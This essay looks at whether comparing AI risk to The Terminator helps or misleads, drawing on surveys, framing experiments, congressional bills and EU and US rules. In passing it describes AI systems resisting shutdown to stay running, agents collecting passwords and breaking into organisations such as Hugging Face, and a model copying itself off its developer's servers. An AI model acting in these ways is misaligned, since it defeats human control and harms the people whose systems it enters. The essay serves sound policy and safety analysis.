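In its 2018 report, the Royal Society argued that most stories about AI concern either a tiny part of current research or things that may be decades or centuries away. It worried that false fears could lead people to reject useful technology or misunderstand changes already happening. For example, people who picture a robot taking over a worker's job may overlook how new kinds of business change work in other ways.

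Piper thinks the film makes people worry too little, because they laugh at a serious danger, while the Royal Society thinks such stories make people worry too much about the wrong thing. Both could be right about different people, but whether mentioning the film is wise depends on which effect is more common.

### What Skynet wants

skluug replies that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film it decides that all people are a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back. Killing people is a way for Skynet to stay switched on.

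This is close to what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things along the way. An AI can't cure a disease or win a war if somebody switches it off, so either goal gives it a reason to prevent that. HAL 9000 similarly turns on its crew because it thinks their plan to disconnect it endangers the mission. skluug suspects critics are remembering *The Matrix*, in which a program compares humanity to a plague.

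Skynet also meets the two conditions skluug's argument depends on, since it is more powerful than people and doesn't share their goals. The time travel is silly, but people who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* aren't asking about time travel. The film makes the fight between people and machines fairly even. If a real AI would be far cleverer than Skynet, skluug says, the risk is worse than in the film.

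skluug also thinks that denying the likeness is evasive. A speaker who says "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then describes machines wiping out humanity leaves listeners wondering what they have misunderstood. This seems right about some speakers. But skluug's stronger charge, that such denials are fundamentally dishonest, goes too far, because a likeness depends on which features matter. Someone who says no may simply mean that there won't be any humanoid robots.

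skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped win political support for tracking asteroids. But a comet had recently hit Jupiter, so people had also seen a real impact in the news, and Ord isn't optimistic about repeating this success with other risks. The films also showed the right kind of object, a large rock from space, so viewers who came away worried were worried about the right thing.

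### Leaving the robots in or taking them out

Viewers may not leave *The Terminator* worried about the right thing. skluug's comparison is with Skynet, but audiences spend most of the film watching a humanoid killer. They could conclude that AI is dangerous only if somebody gives it a body and a gun. They could also conclude that people would win, since the heroes keep beating the machines in physical fights.

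Taking the robots out can also mislead people. Dylan Matthews argued in a Vox article that an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator*. He drew on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which some AI systems come to seek influence. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion, so he described highly persuasive machines. Christiano replied that this was a mistake and that he considered control of the military a central example of influence, so what he had meant was closer to the film than the article suggested.

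The Royal Society mentions a compromise in which researchers could use a famous film to start a conversation and then explain what is implausible about it. That might work in a talk or a long article, but a reader who sees only a headline and a picture misses the explanation.

### Rejecting the takeover along with the film

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, AI researcher Yann LeCun and neuroscientist Anthony Zador use the film to reject fears of a takeover altogether. They argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. The two are often separate in other animals. Orangutans are very intelligent but live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. LeCun and Zador say that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve by natural selection, so it can serve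 whatever goals people set for it.

LeCun and Zador make a good argument against the idea of an AI that wants power for its own sake. A chess program can beat any human player without trying to stop its owner from closing it. But on skluug's reading, Skynet doesn't need a survival instinct either, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. To answer this, LeCun and Zador would have to show that capable AIs won't reason this way, or that people can reliably choose goals for which such reasoning is harmless. Some of OpenAI's agents gathered passwords and access because these might be useful, though nobody had given them a drive to dominate. That is a long way from seizing power, but an argument about instincts doesn't cover this kind of behaviour.

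People who say that AI risk is "not like *The Terminator*" can mean nearly opposite things. LeCun and Zador reject the idea of Skynet but not of robot armies. They say that, at worst, armies of superintelligent robots might fight World War III under human command. Harris and Yudkowsky take something like Skynet seriously and consider the robots a distraction.

### How many people picture a robot

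For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and asked those who had heard of AI to describe it as they would to a friend. Of the 622 who did, about 42% gave a plausible description involving computers that think, learn or make decisions, and 25% (156 people) mentioned robots.

Cave and colleagues summarize their survey as showing that a quarter of people think AI means robots, but some of those people may have mentioned robots as just one example of AI. They also suggest that imagining AI with a body might encourage people to worry about "gun-toting killer robots" instead of biased algorithms. That is a reasonable guess, but the survey didn't test it. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*.

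The survey also asked about eight things AI might do. These three are the most relevant here.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |

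More people were concerned about powerful computers than about smarter weapons, although they thought the weapons were more likely. The statement about computers didn't mention robots or violence. Many people can therefore worry about losing control to AI without being shown an armed robot, though some may have imagined one. The statement about weapons was also hopeful, describing them as strengthening "our" military, which probably made it less alarming.

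### What the news shows

Complaints about robot pictures are common. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025) quote the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem, who compares putting a robot on a story about language models to putting a pear on a story about apples. To check how common such pictures are, they examined 818 images from 589 articles about AI, published in six German newspapers and magazines in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's release. The images showed people more often than robots.

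Two earlier studies of images in AI news coverage gave mixed results. An automated analysis of online news from 2015 to 2019 found that robots were the most common type of image and were becoming more common, though it didn't name all of its news outlets. In the other study, people appeared in 72% of *The New York Times*' AI pictures and 85% of *China Daily*'s, but when the pictures showed the AI itself, it was usually a humanoid robot. This may explain some of the disagreement, because newspapers can print many photographs of executives and scientists and still give readers little idea of what AI looks like except a robot.

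AIhub describes stories about autonomous weapons illustrated with stock images of red-eyed humanoids, some captioned with a note that killer robots do not look like this.

### What people take from the films

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT's release and half after. None were studying science or engineering. Although 45 said they didn't like science fiction, 50 brought it up without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

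The students usually thought the films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and only six thought it entirely unrealistic. Many put the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away, which made them seem less urgent.

These interviews give Piper some support. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like film plots. But the students rarely found the films simply ridiculous, and most could separate a serious worry about control from the films' scenes of burning cities. This is roughly what skluug hopes listeners will do.

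The interviews are weaker evidence about robots, because the interviewers asked students to imagine a terrible future to which "robots and artificial intelligence" contribute. Students who described a war against robots were partly responding to that wording. A small group of students also can't show how common these views are. The later group relied less on films and more on their own use of tools such as ChatGPT, so films may be losing some of their influence.

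In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that people make these references because they judge unfamiliar things by the examples that come to mind most easily, and history has few examples of a new technology threatening everyone. If he is right, telling people to forget *The Terminator* won't help much unless someone gives them an equally memorable example.

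### Changing the name or the picture

Critics of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons, have accused it of using its name to scare people. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she describes on the blog Duck of Minerva. In one question, she asked half of them about "killer robots" and the other half about "autonomous weapons". Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and the slight difference between the two groups fell within the margin of error.

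With 500 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the result makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition was strongest among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military. These groups seem less likely than most to mistake a film for reality. Carpenter also says that campaigners chose the name mainly to interest journalists, which seems to have worked.

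Carpenter and Kevin Young also ran a broader test of science fiction's influence, which they summarize on Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The order made no significant difference to their views overall, and neither did the phrase "killer robots".

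People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if Young and Carpenter had reminded them of the films first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong but give no figure for it in their summary. The question order was random, so the reminder probably did affect the fans. But being a fan was not randomly assigned, and fans may differ from other people in other ways. Effects that appear only in a small subgroup are also more likely to be flukes.

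Other wording does change opinions. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), a reply to Carpenter in Duck of Minerva, reports that support for autonomous weapons rises when researchers present them as more necessary. People seem to respond more to a reason for having a weapon than to its name.

The closest experiment on pictures is *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021). In March 2020, it gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI with randomly varied text and pictures. Some people read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it could end humanity, some both and some neither. Some saw pictures of Alexa and Siri, some saw two friendly real robots, some saw film villains (including a Terminator and the Skynet logo), and some saw no pictures. Everyone then answered questions about developing,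 funding and banning AI, which gave a score from 0 to 4 for their support of it.

The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. The text had a small effect, with support averaging 2.59 among people who read the hopeful text and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. The effect of the pictures depended slightly on the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful text with Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the frightening text with the film villains. This interaction accounted for only about 1% of the variation in answers.

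Each picture group had about 500 people, so chance alone could produce a difference of about a tenth of a point, and the experiment might have missed a real effect of that size. It also measured support for AI in general, and a person could support AI research and still have badly wrong ideas about the danger. Because the Terminator and the Skynet logo appeared together, the results can't show whether people react differently to a robot and a network.

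All these experiments test how one more mention of killer robots affects people who have heard of them for decades. In a book on autonomous weapons quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018), Paul Scharre wonders whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had never made his films. That is hard to test by experiment, because the people in the control group know the films too.

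### Whether frightening stories crowd out other concerns

Hoes and Gilardi tested the Royal Society's worry about distraction more directly, in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk. The headlines made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this counts against the idea that individuals have a limited amount of concern to divide among risks. The experiments don't show how governments and research funders divide their money and time.

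A less direct version of the worry is that talk of catastrophe makes AI look powerful, which brings in investment and draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. For example, ChatGPT might have caused both the investment and the talk of catastrophe, and more investment wouldn't necessarily stop people from dealing with present harms.

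Fiction can broaden people's concerns. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people listed possible harms, which researchers sorted into 17 kinds. Without a story, the answers were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly across five kinds. Reading a story raised that number to about eight, and reading and discussing one raised it to 13. But these stories were about particular medical uses of AI, and a film everybody already knows may not prompt as much new thinking.

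### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No study appears to have compared picturing AI risk as a robot with picturing it as a network. Two recent studies come close, but neither varied whether the AI had a body. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings, including a warning by Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured opinions before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026.

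A suitable experiment would give everyone the same basic story about an AI whose goals differ from ours, with the same number of deaths and the same stated chance of happening. In one version the AI would attack with robots, and in the other it would work through computer networks and people it hired. Each version would come in three forms, with a statement that the danger is like *The Terminator*, a statement that it isn't, or no mention of the film.

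Afterwards, the researchers would ask how likely and how serious the danger seemed, and whether it seemed ridiculous, to test Piper's claim. To test understanding, they would describe new situations, such as an AI that has no robots but can hire staff and move money, and ask which were dangerous. They would also ask which safeguards people wanted and how concerned they were about present harms, and would repeat the questions a month later.

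Earlier experiments found that text and pictures had small effects, so this experiment would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between any two of the six groups, it would need about 1,600 people in each, or nearly 10,000 in total. It would also need separate samples of engineers and officials, who might be put off by a film more easily than the general public would.

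## Which research and laws each picture leads to

Engineers and officials help decide what gets studied and what the law covers, so a misleading picture could do more harm among them than among the general public. Some researchers already complain about this, but they disagree about which picture is misleading.

### Two complaints of neglect

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar complain that people who study the ethics of military AI concentrate on killer robots, asking whether a machine may decide to kill and who would be to blame. Dubber and Lazar worry more about military AI agents built to plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

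People who worry more about disembodied AI argue that an armed robot needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, so a single rogue one is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe, while a cyber agent could copy itself and keep attacking. States would probably aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these puts pressure on a rival. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills its leaders. The comparison between robots and cyber agents is a little unfair, because it sets one robot against software that multiplies. If an army's million drones all ran the same faulty program, the result would be much worse than an industrial accident.

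In one of Dubber and Lazar's examples, a government tells its agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission's network and learns from internal documents that staff print the voter rolls a week before the vote. It therefore wipes the servers and backups the day before the printing. Printing the rolls earlier would have defeated this attack, so Dubber and Lazar want countries to invest in backups that don't depend on computers. They also want research on AI that could fight a rogue agent. When they wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

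Advocates of physical AI safety complain that nearly all AI safety research concerns language models. They point out that training programmes have helped hundreds of people start work on language models, while robot safety has no equivalent. But they also say that robot safety research needs robots and simulators, whereas someone can start studying chatbots with an ordinary computer. Cost may therefore explain part of the neglect, however researchers picture the danger.

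Both complaints could be true, since one is mainly about military ethicists and the other about AI safety researchers. Nobody seems to have counted papers, money or staff in a way that would test either complaint. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers concerned safety, but that figure doesn't separate work on robots from work on software. The billions that investors have put into robot companies mostly pay for building robots, so they don't show how much safety research is being done.

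Dubber and Lazar rely on examples, such as reports on autonomous weapons, which show that large organizations care about armed machines but not that this concern took attention away from software. They also cite research on how AI could help at nearly every stage of a cyberattack. Their complaint is therefore better understood as being that researchers treat AI hacking as ordinary cybersecurity and overlook how it could become a catastrophe. That was more convincing before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organizations' computers. But those agents belonged to companies, and armies are unlikely to publish reports of similar break-ins by theirs.

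### The congressman who dismissed evil robots

The unnamed congressman whom Butterick quotes on "an army of evil robots" is almost certainly Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI who has used nearly the same words for years. In March 2023, according to his *Media* page, he said he spent a surprising amount of time telling colleagues that the main dangers would not come from robots with lasers in their eyes. A Press Herald profile that year said he had made the point "many times". The closest match is in the Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, where he says the dangers "do not include things like an army of evil robots".

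He connected the remark to his view of regulation. In an article for Ripon Forum, he wrote that AI is "fundamentally still just software" and can only do what people tell it to do. He considered deepfakes and government surveillance more realistic risks. Fox News' *Lawmakers, tech experts sound alarm over artificial intelligences potential dangers* reports that he also mentioned privacy and monopolies, and that he wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields. MeriTalk reported that he told an audience in March 2024 that Congress could take more time over longer-term harms because "we have more runway".

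The argument for leaving AI to existing agencies is reasonable if AI is like other software. Agencies that already deal with medicines or monopolies know their subjects, and a new agency would have to learn them. Dismissing the picture of armed robots makes the argument more persuasive by making the alternative sound silly. But the argument depends much more on the claim that AI does only what people tell it to do, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no instruction to attack it.

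Another congressman, Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, told Klepper in *A congressman wanted to understand AI* that no robots with red eyes were coming soon but that "other deeper existential risks" needed attention. Klepper's examples of these risks include job losses and deepfakes, so Beyer may not have meant human extinction.

Obernolte has since proposed much stronger rules. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would make the largest developers hire independent auditors every six months. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that the model causes by helping to make a weapon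 of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also includes audits. Its duties depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government pause a model in an emergency. The June draft would also have stopped states for three years from making new laws about how companies build AI, and the July bill still limits what states can do.

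Obernolte did not have to start believing in robot armies to change his position. His view of the films is compatible with both waiting and compulsory audits, so it can't be the main explanation for either. His dislike of large new bureaucracies explains his earlier position at least as well.

### Rules for models, machines and weapons

By late 2026, the rules that matter most here applied to quite different things.

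| Rules | Who has duties | What brings a system under them | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Model developers | The strictest duties normally start at 10²⁵ operations of training | Applied since August 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law | Model developers | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Applied since January 2026 |
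| New York's RAISE Act | Large model developers | Similar to California's | Due to apply from January 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers and sellers | Being a machine, which includes most robots | Due to replace an older law in January 2027 |
| Law of war | States and armed groups | Use in an armed conflict | Applies, but without a treaty on autonomous weapons |

Illinois also has a frontier law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that Obernolte's June draft would have "federalized" all three states' laws, which critics thought might mean abolishing them.

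The frontier laws use the amount of computation in training as a rough sign of danger, and this works badly for robots. OpenVLA, a robot model published in 2024, started from a language model with 7 billion parameters that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Meta needed roughly 8 × 10²² operations. California's threshold is about 1,000 times higher than that, even when the later training on robot data is included. A company could therefore sell a million robots running such a model without coming under the frontier law. Newer robot models may be larger, and a robot that used a leading chatbot for planning would at least depend on a model that the law covers.

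Machinery law has the opposite weakness, because it suits machines that behave the same a year after their safety test as they did during it. Perlo and colleagues say that current robot rules are a poor fit for systems that keep learning and act with much autonomy. In 2025 they also found the overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules "confusing and tangled". The AI Act's rules for AI in safety-critical products did not yet apply in late 2026.

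The AI Act excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Europe's machinery rules also exclude weapons and machines specially designed for military use. An armed robot dog therefore faces fewer European product rules than a robot lawnmower, although the army using it must still obey the law of war.

### Another two years of weapons talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with rules on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They define autonomous weapons "by what they do rather than what they look like" (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The definition can therefore cover an ordinary-looking drone but may exclude a humanoid robot under remote control.

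The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the members instead gave a group of government experts two years to write an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, but the International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.

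About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, but that vote could not override the objections in Geneva.

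Until there is an agreement, the existing law of war requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. These duties are harder to carry out with an autonomous weapon, because the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when.

The weapons talks would probably not cover a cyber agent that shut down a power station, even if people died as a result. The UN discusses cyberattacks separately, and in 2015 its members endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. Dubber and Lazar's cyber agents would fall outside most of these rules, because the AI Act doesn't apply to purely military systems and the weapons talks are about a different kind of weapon.

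### Three hazards under these rules

Someone who tricks a household robot into pouring boiling water on a visitor has probably committed assault. European safety law also requires the manufacturer to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a manufacturer would struggle to claim that this misuse was unforeseeable, since researchers have published ways to trick robots. The new Machinery Regulation adds protection against software tampering, though some home robots may instead count as household appliances, which have their own safety rules. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall, but usually after people have been hurt.

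The existing rules cover this hazard fairly well while it stays small, but less well if a shared fault injures a few people a day in each of many cities. California's frontier law limits its definition of catastrophe to harm from a single incident, so thousands of separate injuries might never meet it. Product regulators could still act, but they would have to notice the pattern first.

The frontier rules best fit the case of an AI that copies itself from its developer's servers to rented chips, at least before it escapes. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. California requires a report if losing control of a model causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. An escaped copy that ran quietly and hurt nobody might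 not meet either condition.

None of these laws makes anyone responsible for finding the copy after it escapes. The FRONTIER Act's emergency pause and the AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown power would work best on machines the developer controls, so they would do little about copies of a published model. The Los Angeles Times compares what OpenAI's model did in July to a string of crimes "if it were human". But prosecutors can't charge software, and the developer may not have intended any crime.

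These rules are even less suited to the harm that agents with different owners can cause together. If hundreds of hospitals used AI agents to buy medicines, a rumour of a shortage could lead each agent to order six months' supply, and the medicine would run out. Each agent would have done what its hospital wanted, and every developer might have met all its duties under the frontier laws. Those duties mostly concern one developer's models at a time, so nobody has to test how all the agents behave together.

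Some industries have rules for this kind of problem. Stock exchanges can halt trading, and EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs and be able to stop them. Competition law covers price-fixing, but usually only when companies have agreed to it, and pricing programs might keep prices high without an agreement. From December 2026 a new EU liability law treats software as a product, which would help injured patients if they could show that an agent was defective, but in the hospital example there may be no defect. No general law covers the harm in industries that lack their own rules.

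### Other reasons why the laws look like this

Europe's machinery rules and the laws on frontier AI seem to have come mostly from causes other than whether their writers pictured robots or networks. Europe has had a common law on machinery since 1989, and it covers robots because they are machines. The AI Act leaves out military systems largely because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member countries. Regulators can easily find the developers of very large models, so even someone who worries about robots has a practical reason to regulate those developers. California's definition of catastrophe includes an AI acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder if a person did it, whether or not the AI uses a robot.

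Events seem to have influenced lawmakers too. Obernolte published his draft in early June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain the draft, though it may have helped his July bill win support. The Los Angeles Times quotes a legal researcher who thinks such a serious bill would have been unrealistic not long before. That is a judgement about the political mood, and it doesn't show which event or picture changed that mood.

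The name "killer robots" is the most plausible case of a picture affecting policy. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in April 2013, and the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons under a 1980 weapons treaty took place in May 2014. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events, and found that campaigners had chosen the name mainly to interest journalists. Such research can show how campaigners use a picture with diplomats, which a public survey can't. But the talks might have begun even under a duller name, because a UN investigator had also called for a pause on autonomous weapons in 2013 and armies were already developing them. More than a decade later, the name has not been enough to overcome some countries' objections to a treaty.
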